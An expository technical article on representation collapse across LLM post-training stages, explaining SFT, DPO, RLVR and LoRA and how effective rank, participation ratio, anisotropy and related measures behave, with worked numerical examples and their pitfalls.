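# Representation collapse across post-training stages: what effective rank, anisotropy and CKA can and cannot show

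## Post-training stages, hidden states and the meanings of collapse

Representation collapse is a measurable concentration of a neural network's internal vectors into fewer, or more similar, directions. Researchers have recently begun to look for it in the post-training of large language models, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, a programmer or an agent. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over trillions of tokens of text. Post-training is far shorter, and developers run it in stages, each with its own data and objective. Every stage shifts the model's internal vectors. Effective rank, anisotropy and centred kernel alignment (CKA) are general statistics that each summarize some aspect of those vectors in one number. Interpreting them requires some familiarity with the stages, the vectors and the several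 unrelated things that researchers call "collapse".

### What each stage does

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with example responses, written by people or by another model. It raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of the response. The objective is essentially the same as in pretraining, applied to different texts.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline. Older methods trained a separate reward model on such pairs and then ran reinforcement learning against it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simple cross-entropy loss that needs no reinforcement learning.

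Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no example responses. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and a program checks, for example, whether the final number is correct, the unit tests pass or the answer is under 200 words. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, samples 16 responses per prompt and scores each by its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the above-average responses more likely.

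LoRA is a way of carrying out a stage and can be used with any of these objectives. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze the original weight matrix W₀ and train only an added matrix BA, so the layer uses W₀ + BA. If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, with r much smaller than d or k. For GPT-3, using r = 4 on two of the attention matrices cut the size of a saved fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

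Developers run the stages in sequence, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) used SFT, a preference stage (DPO) and RLVR, and published its largest model's scores after each. The average over its test suite rose from 77.5 after SFT to 79.6 after DPO and 80.7 after RLVR. Some individual scores fell even as the average rose. The score on a competition mathematics test, for example, dropped from 63.4 to 59.9 after DPO, then rose to 67.3 after RLVR. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) used the same three stages and released checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), so outsiders can study each stage separately. More recent recipes have more stages. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) has four, one of which trains twelve specialist models that the last stage combines into one. *Rufus-Air* (2026) has eight, from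 SFT through reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of agent work to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

One reason to post-train in stages rather than on everything at once is that the methods have complementary weaknesses. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, sort the methods by who produced the text. Outside examples can expose a model to behaviour it would not yet reliably produce itself. Training on the model's own output corrects what it actually does, but has little to reinforce if good behaviour almost never appears. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), for example, reinforcement learning on code and agent tasks could hardly proceed without SFT, because the base model barely produced well-formed code or valid tool calls to reward. SFT does not always have to come first. Ettinger and colleagues also ran RLVR straight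 from their base model, though they had already mixed in instructions and reasoning traces late in its pretraining.

Yang and colleagues also have practical reasons for training one domain at a time. They can tune the settings to each domain, and responses of similar length waste less computing time. To limit damage, they train instruction-following first, because it lowered human-preference scores, while the later RLHF stage had a negligible effect on instruction-following. Some scores still fell, so they added a distillation stage to recover them, using the best earlier checkpoint for each domain as the teacher.

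### Hidden states and their spectrum

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the token has a vector of d numbers, called its hidden state, which depends on the token and the text before it. In the largest GPT-3 model, d is 12,288. The next layer takes these vectors as input, and the model uses the last layer's vectors to compute its scores for the next token.

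Two checkpoints have to be compared on the same texts, because otherwise a change in the vectors might only reflect a change in the texts. This fixed set of texts is called the reference corpus. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one with 12,000 prompts and their responses, balanced over six kinds of material such as code, mathematics and refusals. For the main measurements, every checkpoint is given the stored responses instead of generating its own. The drawback is that the stored responses may become less and less like anything the trained model would write. The choice of texts also limits what can be found. For example, a corpus with no harmful requests is poorly suited to detecting a change in how the model refuses.

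Take one layer, and stack the hidden states of n tokens from the corpus as the rows of a matrix H with n rows and d columns. The average row is the mean, μ. Subtracting μ from every row gives a centred matrix C, and the covariance matrix is

Σ = CᵀC / (n − 1).

The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix Σ are the variances of the coordinates, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. The eigenvectors of Σ are the principal directions of the data, which are at right angles to one another, and each eigenvalue is the variance along one of them. The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest.

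Each token's hidden state can be treated as a point in space. In three dimensions, if the points form a round ball, the variance is the same in every direction and the eigenvalues are equal. If the points form a flat pancake, one eigenvalue is close to zero, and if they form a needle, only one is large. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, but their eigenvalues describe the shape of the points in the same way.

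A small example shows why researchers use eigenvalues rather than the variance of each coordinate. The points (1, 1), (2, 2), (−1, −1) and (−2, −2) have a variance of 3.33 in each coordinate, but they all lie on one diagonal line, and their eigenvalues are 6.67 and 0. Four points at the corners of a square with the same variance in each coordinate have eigenvalues of 3.33 and 3.33. The total variance is also the same in both cases, so only the eigenvalues distinguish the line from the square. They do not identify the directions in which the points vary, because rotating either set of points leaves the eigenvalues unchanged.

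### The worry about a chain of stages

Each stage may improve the skill it targets while leaving fewer directions in use for the next. Liu and colleagues give a rough mechanism. If a stage's updates act mainly along a few directions, variance grows along those and stays low along the others. If the next task depends on a distinction that the model encodes along a low-variance direction, training must either strengthen that direction, which takes larger changes to the weights, or reuse a dominant one and disturb whatever already depends on it. Benchmark scores could rise at every stage while new skills become steadily harder to add.

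The argument relies on a linear approximation, and it is incomplete because a later layer can amplify a low-variance direction by giving it a large weight. The network can therefore still use that direction unless its variance is zero. The plausible harm is slower learning within a fixed training budget. Researchers also disagree about whether post-training flattens the cloud of hidden states. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, describe SFT and DPO as expanding it.

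### Other things that go by similar names

Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse in classifiers in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). When training continues after a network has stopped making errors on its training set, the last-layer vectors in each class converge toward the class mean, and the means spread out at equal angles. With ten classes, only nine directions keep appreciable variance, and the classifier may still work very well. But *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found several settings in which more collapse on the training data went with worse performance on test data or new tasks, so even for classifiers, the geometry alone does not show whether collapse is good or bad. The result does not apply directly to language models, whose "classes" are the tokens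 of the vocabulary. There are usually far more tokens than dimensions, so the class means cannot all be at equal angles.

Output diversity is a property of finished text. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced its loss through the Olmo 3 checkpoints by drawing 16 answers to each prompt and averaging the distance in meaning between them. SFT on reasoning traces from two teacher models removed 62 per cent of the base model's diversity. After Olmo's developers ran a further round of SFT from that checkpoint on broader data, a median of 40 per cent of the lost diversity returned, which suggests that the training data, and not just the method, affects diversity. These results don't show what happened to the hidden states. A model can give 16 near-identical answers to each of a thousand prompts while its hidden states for those prompts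 remain widely spread. Output diversity and hidden-state diversity are easy to confuse because the Vendi score, one of the measures used in the paper, takes the entropy of a set of eigenvalues, as effective rank does. The Vendi score's eigenvalues, however, come from a table of similarities between answers.

Model collapse usually refers to what happens when successive models train on text that earlier models generated. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe the training data of round t as a mixture of (1 − λ) parts human text and λ parts text from the current model. Rare patterns become slightly rarer in each round, and the loss carries over to the next. With no human text, the distribution ends up on a single outcome. Post-training data often contain another model's writing, as Olmo 3's reasoning traces do, but one pass from teacher to student is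 not a loop of this kind. The term is also used more loosely, and *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, an abstract on the website of the research group EleutherAI, is about output diversity.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an old skill through training on a new one. Xie and Hu place it mainly in classifiers, but it is easy to find in language models too. *ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model on mathematics, web search, e-commerce tasks and instruction-following, in that order. The e-commerce stage cut the model's score on a search benchmark from 45.2 to 14.6 and on contest mathematics from 23.3 to 6.0, roughly the base model's level. Instruction-following training then raised the search score to 33.5, but the mathematics score only to 10.2. Search recovered this much without further search training, which suggests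 that much of the skill was still in the weights and that the model had stopped using it.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Yang and colleagues, who describe stages of reinforcement learning on single domains as remarkably resistant to forgetting. Part of the difference may be that the e-commerce stage began with SFT on example trajectories, since Wang and colleagues find that SFT makes broader changes than reinforcement learning. But this cannot fully explain the difference, because the search stage also combined SFT with reinforcement learning and lowered the mathematics score by only 2.5 points.

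### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Plasticity is how well a model learns a new task within a fixed training budget. To measure it, one trains an earlier and a later checkpoint on the same unfamiliar task, with the same data and number of steps, and compares their final performance. Plasticity is easily confused with forgetting, which is measured by repeating an old test on the new checkpoint.

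A model can forget old skills and still learn new ones well, or keep its old skills and learn new ones slowly. In the experiment of Wang and colleagues, the checkpoint that had forgotten most of its search and mathematics skills could still learn, since its score on an instruction-following test rose from 41.3 to 84.8 in the next stage. Determining whether it learned less well than a fresh model would require a matched run from the base model.

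### Why few directions may be enough

Low dimension is not a fault in itself, because useful changes to a model are often low-rank. Hu and colleagues found that an update of rank one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3, even though the matrices being updated have a full rank of 12,288.

However, the rank of an update differs from the number of directions that the hidden states occupy. Adding BA to W₀ can lower the rank of the weight matrix by at most r, and it shifts the layer's output within the r directions that the columns of B span. If the shift is large and varies from token to token, the hidden states spread out along those directions and their spectrum becomes more top-heavy, although the other directions may have lost no variance.

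A specialized model should also differ from its base. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that mathematical training ought to change how a model represents mathematics, and that safety training ought to produce refusals. They are concerned about concentration beyond what the skill needs, but a spectrum doesn't show where that excess begins.

Anyone who uses a geometric statistic as a diagnostic therefore needs to know whether the geometry of the hidden states changed from one checkpoint to the next on the same corpus, whether that change affects the model's outputs, and whether it affects how well the model learns the next task given the same data and budget.

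## Effective rank and other counts of the directions in use

The spectrum of a layer's hidden states has thousands of eigenvalues, so researchers comparing two checkpoints condense them with soft counts, in which a direction with little variance adds only a little to the total. Counting the non-zero eigenvalues does not help, because with enough text nearly every direction has some variance, if only from rounding error.

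### Effective rank

The most common of these counts comes from signal processing. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed it in 2007 for problems in which engineers adjust parameters until a matrix loses rank. Ordinary rank is a whole number, so it changes in jumps and gradient methods cannot minimize it. Effective rank varies smoothly. For hidden states, divide each eigenvalue λᵢ of the covariance matrix by the sum of all of them, which gives each direction's share of the variance, and then take the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

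pᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

effective rank = exp(H)

The entropy H measures how evenly the directions share the variance. If one direction has all of it, H is 0 and the effective rank is 1. If k directions have equal shares, H is ln k and the effective rank is k. Roy and Vetterli prove that the effective rank always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank.

Suppose a layer has four dimensions, with eigenvalues 4, 3, 2 and 1. Their shares of the total variance are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the four terms of the entropy are 0.367, 0.361, 0.322 and 0.230. These add up to 1.280, so the effective rank is exp(1.280), or 3.60, which means the variance is about as spread out as it would be over 3.6 equal directions. If a later checkpoint has eigenvalues 8.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the total variance is still 10, but the entropy is 0.588 and the effective rank is 1.80.

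A fractional count of directions is hard to picture, and Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, warns against inferring a shape from it. In one of his examples, a long, thin ellipsoid has an effective rank of exactly 2, although it looks nothing like a flat disc. Another ellipsoid, which does look like a disc, has an effective rank of 2.5.

### Participation ratio

The participation ratio squares the sum of the eigenvalues and divides by the sum of their squares:

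PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ² = 1 / Σᵢ pᵢ²

The first example gives 100/30 = 3.33 and the second gives 100/73 = 1.37. As with effective rank, k equal eigenvalues give exactly k. For unequal ones the participation ratio is always lower, and Del Giudice explains why by placing both measures in one family, the exponentials of the Rényi entropies

H_q = ln(Σᵢ pᵢ^q) / (1 − q).

The quantity exp(H_q) approaches the effective rank as q approaches 1 and equals the participation ratio at q = 2. A higher q gives more weight to the large eigenvalues. Del Giudice recommends effective rank for general use and the participation ratio as a more conservative estimate.

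The difference between effective rank and participation ratio matters most when a spectrum has a long tail of small eigenvalues, as those of language models do. A direction with a thousandth of the variance adds 0.0069 to the entropy used for effective rank, but only 0.000001 to the sum of squares used for the participation ratio. If one direction has 90 per cent of the variance and another has the remaining 10 per cent, the effective rank is 1.38 and the participation ratio is 1.22. If that 10 per cent is instead spread evenly over 100 directions, the effective rank rises to 2.19, but the participation ratio rises only to 1.23. A checkpoint could therefore lose 99 of its minor directions with almost no change in its participation ratio.

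Effective rank and participation ratio can move in opposite directions. When two equal eigenvalues account for all the variance, both measures are 2. If one direction then takes 75 per cent of the variance and twenty-five others take 1 per cent each, the effective rank rises to 3.92 and the participation ratio falls to 1.77. Whether the hidden states have expanded or contracted depends on how much weight one gives to the many directions with little variance, so it makes sense to report both measures, as Liu and colleagues do.

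### Top-k variance and the decay exponent

Top-k variance is the share of the total variance that lies along the k largest principal directions:

top-k variance = (λ₁ + … + λₖ) / Σⱼ λⱼ

With k = 1 it is 40 per cent in the first example and 85 per cent in the second. Liu and colleagues use k = 1, 8 and 32. The measure is easy to interpret, but it contains no information about how the remaining variance is distributed, and for k = 1 it depends on the largest eigenvalue alone. (Its reciprocal is the extreme member of Del Giudice's family, which he considers too insensitive for most purposes.)

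In a preliminary experiment, Li and colleagues tested how much models depend on the directions with the most variance. They deleted directions and measured accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. When they kept only the top ten directions, the accuracy of Pythia-1B, a small open model, fell from 0.838 to 0.225, and that of OLMo-2-7B fell from 0.970 to 0.155. Removing the top directions instead had little effect. At least for this task, the models relied heavily on directions with little variance. This is a reason to prefer a measure that includes low-variance directions and to avoid equating variance with importance.

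The decay exponent describes the whole spectrum by its rate of decline. Many spectra roughly follow a power law,

λᵢ ∝ i^(−α),

so that a plot of log λᵢ against log i is close to a straight line with slope −α. A larger α means a steeper decline and fewer directions in use. With 1,000 directions, α = 1 gives an effective rank of about 180 and a participation ratio of 34, and α = 2 gives 5.1 and 2.5. Li and colleagues track the exponent under the name α-ReQ, alongside effective rank. One advantage is that it does not depend on the size of the model. If α stays at 1 and the number of directions doubles to 2,000, the effective rank rises to about 277.

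The exponent's weakness is that it assumes a power law. In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) found that a power law fitted the spectra of healthy image representations well but failed on collapsed ones, which have a plateau of large values followed by a drop. In one test, they used each statistic to choose a learning rate for an image model. Choosing by the exponent gave a model with 36.2 per cent accuracy, while choosing by effective rank gave one with 59.7 per cent, the best available. The exponent may therefore be least reliable when someone is looking for collapse.

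### RankMe, and several computations under one name

In RankMe, Garrido and colleagues use effective rank to judge the quality of self-supervised image models, which learn from unlabelled pictures. Developers usually tune such models by training a classifier on labelled data and checking its accuracy. To avoid needing labels, a developer using RankMe computes the effective rank of the model's embeddings (its output vectors during training) and picks the settings that give the highest value. When Garrido and colleagues chose settings this way for three training methods, the models came within half a percentage point, on average, of those chosen by labelled ImageNet accuracy.

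The theoretical argument for it concerns ordinary rank. A linear classifier cannot produce outputs of higher rank than its inputs, apart from one extra dimension for a constant term, so low rank limits what the classifier can fit, at least until the rank exceeds the number of classes. In the example above, the effective rank fell from 3.60 to 1.80 while the ordinary rank stayed at 4, so this limit did not change. Garrido and colleagues call high rank necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and they advise comparing only runs of the same method.

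Roy and Vetterli's formula also differs from the one above, because they define effective rank for any matrix, using its singular values. For a covariance matrix, the singular values and the eigenvalues are the same. For the centred matrix of hidden states, C, the singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of Σ, multiplied by √(n − 1), a factor that cancels when one computes the shares. Garrido and colleagues apply the definition to the matrix of embeddings, while Li and colleagues apply it to a covariance matrix and also call the result RankMe.

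Square roots bring unequal numbers closer together, so the singular-value version is higher. For eigenvalues 4, 3, 2 and 1, it gives 3.88 instead of 3.60. For 8.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, it gives 3.14 instead of 1.80. If these two sets came from successive checkpoints, effective rank would fall by 50 per cent using eigenvalues and by 19 per cent using singular values.

For hidden states, there is some reason to prefer eigenvalues. Roy and Vetterli show that effective rank is the average number of coefficients needed per vector to approximate a large collection of random vectors jointly. They compute the entropy from the variances of the vectors along their principal directions, which for hidden states are the eigenvalues of Σ.

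Other papers use a different matrix or change the final step. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies the output (or unembedding) matrix, which turns the last hidden state into a score for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses the entropy without taking its exponential.

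| Work | Matrix | Numbers converted to shares | Reported measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrido and colleagues | Image embeddings | Singular values | exp(H) |
| Li and colleagues | Covariance of last-token hidden states | Eigenvalues | exp(H) |
| Liu and colleagues | Covariance of token hidden states, by layer | Eigenvalues | exp(H) / d |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Output matrix | Singular values | exp(H) / min(v, d) |
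| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Uncentred hidden states of one text | Squared singular values | H |

Dividing effective rank by the dimension d puts it between 0 and 1 but doesn't make models of different widths comparable. In the power-law example with α = 1, going from 1,000 to 2,000 directions lowers the normalized value from 0.18 to 0.14, although the spectrum has the same shape. The choice of matrix matters more. The output matrix consists of weights, so its effective rank doesn't depend on a reference corpus. Kulkarni and colleagues found little correlation between its effective rank and that of the last token's hidden states, so a result about one is not evidence about the other.

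### Changes that leave the count the same

A rotation does not change the eigenvalues, so it does not change effective rank, participation ratio, top-k variance or the decay exponent either. This is useful because the next layer's weights could undo a rotation exactly, so a rotation need not change the model's behavior. But two checkpoints can have identical spectra even if the direction that separates refusing from complying has swapped variances with an unrelated one.

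Uniform scaling does not change the effective rank either. Doubling every hidden state multiplies each eigenvalue by four, so each eigenvalue's share of the total stays the same. If the hidden states of all texts shrank equally in every direction toward their mean until they were nearly identical, the effective rank would therefore not fall. Many people would call that a collapse, and detecting it requires reporting the total variance as well.

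Stretching only some coordinates does change the result. Many language models multiply each coordinate by its own learned factor during normalization, so measurements just before and after that step can differ even though the step removes no information.

### How many samples

After centring, n hidden states have a rank of at most n − 1. Five hundred tokens from a model with 4,096 dimensions therefore give an effective rank of no more than 499, whatever the model. The estimate is also too low even when it is well below this ceiling, because a small sample makes the large eigenvalues too large and the small ones too small, so the spectrum looks more uneven than it is.

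Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximate formula for this bias in the participation ratio:

1 / estimate ≈ 1 / samples + 1 / neurons + 1 / true value

The middle term accounts for neuroscientists being able to record only some of the neurons in a brain region. In a language model, every coordinate of a layer is available, so the term drops out if the goal is only to estimate the value for that layer. If the true participation ratio is 100, the estimate is about 50 with 100 samples, 91 with 1,000 and 99 with 10,000. The formula assumes that all the vectors have similar lengths.

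Using the same number of samples for both checkpoints does not remove the bias. Suppose the true participation ratio falls from 1,000 to 500, and each estimate uses 1,000 samples. The estimates are 500 and 333, so the ratio appears to fall by a third when it actually fell by half. Chun and colleagues offer a corrected estimator, which they also tried on a language model. The bias comes from terms that pair a sample with itself, so their estimator averages only over terms that involve different samples.

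Published guidance on how many samples are needed to estimate effective rank is empirical. With 2,048-dimensional embeddings, Garrido and colleagues needed 10,000 images to reach 95 per cent of the final value for two of their methods, and used 25,600 in practice. Li and colleagues also put the requirement at around 10,000 samples, and used 15,000 text sequences with one hidden state from each. Wider models probably need more. Tokens from the same passage have related hidden states, so 10,000 tokens from twenty documents provide much less information than 10,000 tokens from separate documents.

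### Which layer and which tokens

In many language models, the first token's hidden state in the middle layers is often a thousand or more times as long as the others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that this alone lowers the entropy. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, and the first one's vector has length 1,000 while each of the rest has length 1. The first vector's squared length is 1,000,000, and those of the other 999 add up to 999. One direction then holds at least 99.9 per cent of the total squared length, and their bound puts the effective rank below 1.02, however varied the other 999 vectors are. Centring the vectors hardly changes this, because the mean contains only a thousandth of the first token's vector.

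They confirmed the cause by removing what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token in LLaMA3 8B. The token's vector stayed about the same length as the others, and the entropy in the middle layers remained at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. Including the first token may therefore make an otherwise unremarkable middle layer look almost completely collapsed. A post-training stage that changed only the length of that one vector could also shift the result for the entire corpus.

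The position of the other tokens also matters. Li and colleagues use the last token of each sequence because it can draw on all the preceding text and the model uses it to predict the next token. Liu and colleagues pool tokens from the whole text, but also measure prompts, early and late parts of responses, and reasoning passages separately. They suggest that training on long reasoning traces might leave the prompts' hidden states as diverse as before while making late reasoning steps more alike. A single figure for all tokens could obscure this. The choice of layer does not always change the conclusion. Li and colleagues found the same sequence of contraction and expansion during pretraining in intermediate layers as in the last one.

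### What a fall in effective rank means

If two checkpoints process the same texts, and the researcher uses the same formula, layer and tokens with an adequate sample, a lower effective rank in the later checkpoint means that variance is less evenly spread over directions. This can happen without any direction losing variance. If the eigenvalues change from 4, 3, 2 and 1 to 34, 3, 2 and 1, the effective rank falls from 3.60 to 1.78, roughly as far as in the first example, where three directions lost variance to the largest one. In this case, the largest direction grew and the other three were unchanged. Publishing the unnormalized eigenvalues would distinguish the two cases.

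A fall in effective rank does not show that information has disappeared. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that hidden states from the compressed middle layers work best for embedding tasks, such as classifying texts or finding similar ones.

Only experiments can show whether the fall in effective rank makes the model worse or slower to learn. RankMe succeeded on image models trained by the same method with different settings. Successive post-training stages differ in both data and objective, and Kulkarni and colleagues recommend comparing geometric measures only between models trained under matched settings. The closest equivalent for a chain of stages would be to run the same stage several times with different settings and check whether the runs with lower effective rank do worse on the next task.

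## Anisotropy: when hidden states point the same way

Anisotropy is the tendency of hidden states to point in similar directions. Effective rank and the related counts don't measure it, because they are computed from the covariance matrix, which is calculated after subtracting the mean hidden state. If a post-training stage added the same large vector to every hidden state, all of them would point nearly the same way, but the covariance spectrum would not change.

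### Average cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the anisotropy of a layer as the average cosine between the hidden states of words drawn at random from different contexts:

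A = average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over pairs with i ≠ j

Vectors spread evenly over all directions would have an average cosine of 0. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last of its 12 layers, so two unrelated words had almost parallel hidden states there. Ethayarajh needed this average as a baseline for judging how much the sentence affects a word's hidden state. For example, one word's hidden states in different sentences might have an average cosine of 0.95. If random words average 0, the sentence hardly affects the word's hidden state, but if they average 0.99, the word's hidden states differ more from each other than those of random words do.

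### Where the concern came from

The idea that anisotropy is a defect began with research on weights rather than hidden states. *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2019) examined the word embeddings of a Transformer trained to translate English into German. These embeddings form a table with one vector per word, which the model used both to represent input words and to score candidates for the next word. The vectors lay in a narrow cone, and nearly every pair had a positive cosine. Word2Vec, an older method of learning word vectors, produced embeddings that spread out around the origin. Gao and colleagues argued that the cone limits how well a model can tell words apart.

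Gao and colleagues explain the cone in the embeddings by how training moves them. The model scores a word by the dot product of its embedding with the current hidden state, and each training step moves the correct word's embedding toward the hidden state and every other embedding away from it. Since even a common word like "is" makes up only about 1 per cent of the text, almost every embedding spends nearly all of training moving away from hidden states. If some direction points away from all the hidden states at once, the rare words drift that way together and form the cone. Gao and colleagues prove that such a direction exists exactly when the hidden states lie to one side of the origin, meaning that their convex hull (the smallest convex region containing them) leaves it out. They argue that this is almost always the case in models with layer normalization.

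As a remedy, they added the average cosine between embeddings to the training loss. This lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2.0 points on one benchmark and raised scores by about one point in each translation direction. *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* (2020) later proved that embeddings can still degenerate under certain conditions despite this penalty.

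### How a shared mean produces anisotropy

Write each hidden state as the mean plus a deviation, hᵢ = μ + cᵢ. The deviations average to zero, so the dot product of two different hidden states is, on average, about ‖μ‖². The squared length of a hidden state is, on average, ‖μ‖² plus the total variance. If the lengths are fairly uniform, then

A ≈ ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + Σⱼ λⱼ)

With a squared mean length of 9 and a total variance of 1, the average cosine is 0.9. Subtracting the mean reduces it to about 0. The formula contains only the sum of the eigenvalues, so the average cosine is the same whether the variance lies along one direction or a thousand.

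The average cosine can rise for two reasons. Suppose it goes from 0.75 to 0.9 between checkpoints. The squared length of the mean hidden state may have grown from 3 to 9 while the total variance stayed at 1, so the hidden states are as far apart as before. Or the total variance may have fallen from 3 to 1 while the squared length of the mean stayed at 9, so the hidden states have moved closer together. Reporting the two quantities separately would show which happened.

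### A trap in the centred version

Because a shift in the mean can dominate the raw figure, Liu and colleagues compute average cosine both before and after centring. They define angular collapse as an increase in average cosine after accounting for mean shifts. Unfortunately, if the centred vectors have equal lengths, their average cosine is a constant. The n vectors add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too. Expanding that square gives n squared lengths plus the dot products of all n(n − 1) ordered pairs. If every vector has length L,

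0 = nL² + n(n − 1)L²A

A = −1/(n − 1)

For 10,000 hidden states, this average cosine is −0.0001, whatever the spectrum. For example, the points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are spread equally over two directions, while two points at (1, 0) and two at (−1, 0) lie along only one. The average cosine is −1/3 in both cases.

Squaring each cosine before averaging solves this, because opposite vectors then count as aligned instead of cancelling out parallel ones. For centred vectors of equal length, and with each vector's pairing with itself included,

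average of cos² over all n² pairs = Σᵢ pᵢ² = 1 / PR

where the pᵢ are the shares of variance and PR is the participation ratio. To see why, scale the vectors to length 1 and put their dot products in an n × n table. The sum of the squared entries of a symmetric table equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues, and the non-zero eigenvalues of this one are n times the shares pᵢ. For the four points above, the average squared cosine is 1/2 when they use two directions and 1 when they use one. The self-pairs add about 1/n to the average, which is the small-sample bias that Chun and colleagues correct for in the participation ratio.

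Liu and colleagues also try a training penalty intended to keep representations diverse, and this penalty does use the squared cosine of centred hidden states. It therefore depends on the spectrum, even though the average unsquared cosine after centring may not.

Real hidden states differ in length, so their average cosine after centring is not fixed. Centring makes the vectors average to zero, but the average cosine depends on their average after each is scaled to length 1, which may not be zero. The giant first token described earlier is an extreme case. Suppose the first of 1,000 tokens has a vector of length 1,000 and the others have vectors of length 1 in unrelated directions. The average cosine is close to 0. The mean has a length of about 1 and points along the first token's vector, so subtracting it gives the other 999 vectors a common component about as long as the vectors themselves.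 Their average cosine rises to about 0.5, so centring creates the anisotropy it was meant to remove. The average squared cosine also rises, to about 0.25, so it is better to drop the first token before computing the mean.

The constant also depends on subtracting the mean of the same vectors. If a researcher subtracts the base model's mean from a later checkpoint's vectors, the average cosine measures how far the mean has moved. A shift with a squared length of 0.25, against a total variance of 1, gives an average cosine of 0.2. Similarly, subtracting the mean of the whole corpus and then averaging over the mathematics texts alone measures how far those texts lie from everything else. Both numbers can be useful, but neither measures concentration into fewer directions.

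### The partition-function measure

Another measure of isotropy responds to both the mean and the spectrum. It comes from a model of text in Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, where a vector c represents the current topic and the probability of word w is proportional to exp(c·v_w), with v_w the word's vector. To turn these quantities into probabilities, one divides by their sum over the vocabulary, the partition function:

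Z(c) = Σ_w exp(c·v_w)

Arora and colleagues prove that if the word vectors have no preferred direction, Z(c) is nearly the same for almost every c. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, made a score out of this by comparing the smallest and largest values of Z(c) over all vectors c of length 1:

I = min Z(c) / max Z(c)

The score ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect isotropy. Mu and Viswanath expand the exponential and show that, to a first approximation, the score is 1 if the mean is zero. The second approximation also requires the largest and smallest singular values to be equal. When they subtracted the mean and removed the top few principal directions from the word vectors, the score rose from 0.7 to 0.95 for Word2Vec and from 0.065 to 0.6 for GloVe.

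Unlike cosine, the score depends on the scale of the vectors. Suppose the mean has length 3 and the deviations are spread evenly in all directions. Then Z(c) is largest along the mean and smallest in the opposite direction, and I = exp(−3)/exp(3), or 0.0025. Shrinking every vector by a factor of ten leaves all the angles unchanged but raises I to 0.55. The score also depends on how it is estimated. Mu and Viswanath take c only from the eigenvectors of VᵀV, where the rows of V are the word vectors. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, and testing only one sign of each would give 0.05 instead of 0.0025 for the example before shrinking.

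For vectors of equal length, the measures compare as follows.

| Measure | Depends on the shared mean | Depends on how evenly directions share the variance | Changes if all vectors double in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | Yes | No | No |
| Average cosine after centring | No | No | No |
| Average squared cosine after centring | No | Yes | No |
| Partition-function score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
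| Effective rank | No | Yes | No |

The score has a natural meaning for a language model's output matrix, because the hidden state corresponds to c and the matrix's rows correspond to the word vectors. Its meaning is less natural for a set of hidden states. Even for the output matrix, Kulkarni and colleagues found that the score stayed within a narrow range regardless of how well their models performed.

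### Rogue dimensions

The average cosine between hidden states can depend on very few coordinates. A cosine is a sum of one term per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) calculated how much each coordinate contributed for 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens. In the last layer of GPT-2, three of the 768 coordinates supplied 97 per cent of an average cosine of 0.885. In two late layers of XLNet, another language model, a single coordinate supplied about 99 per cent or more. That coordinate had a mean of 180 in the last layer, while the others averaged −0.08. Timkey and van Schijndel call such coordinates rogue dimensions and conclude that anisotropy is not a property of the whole space.

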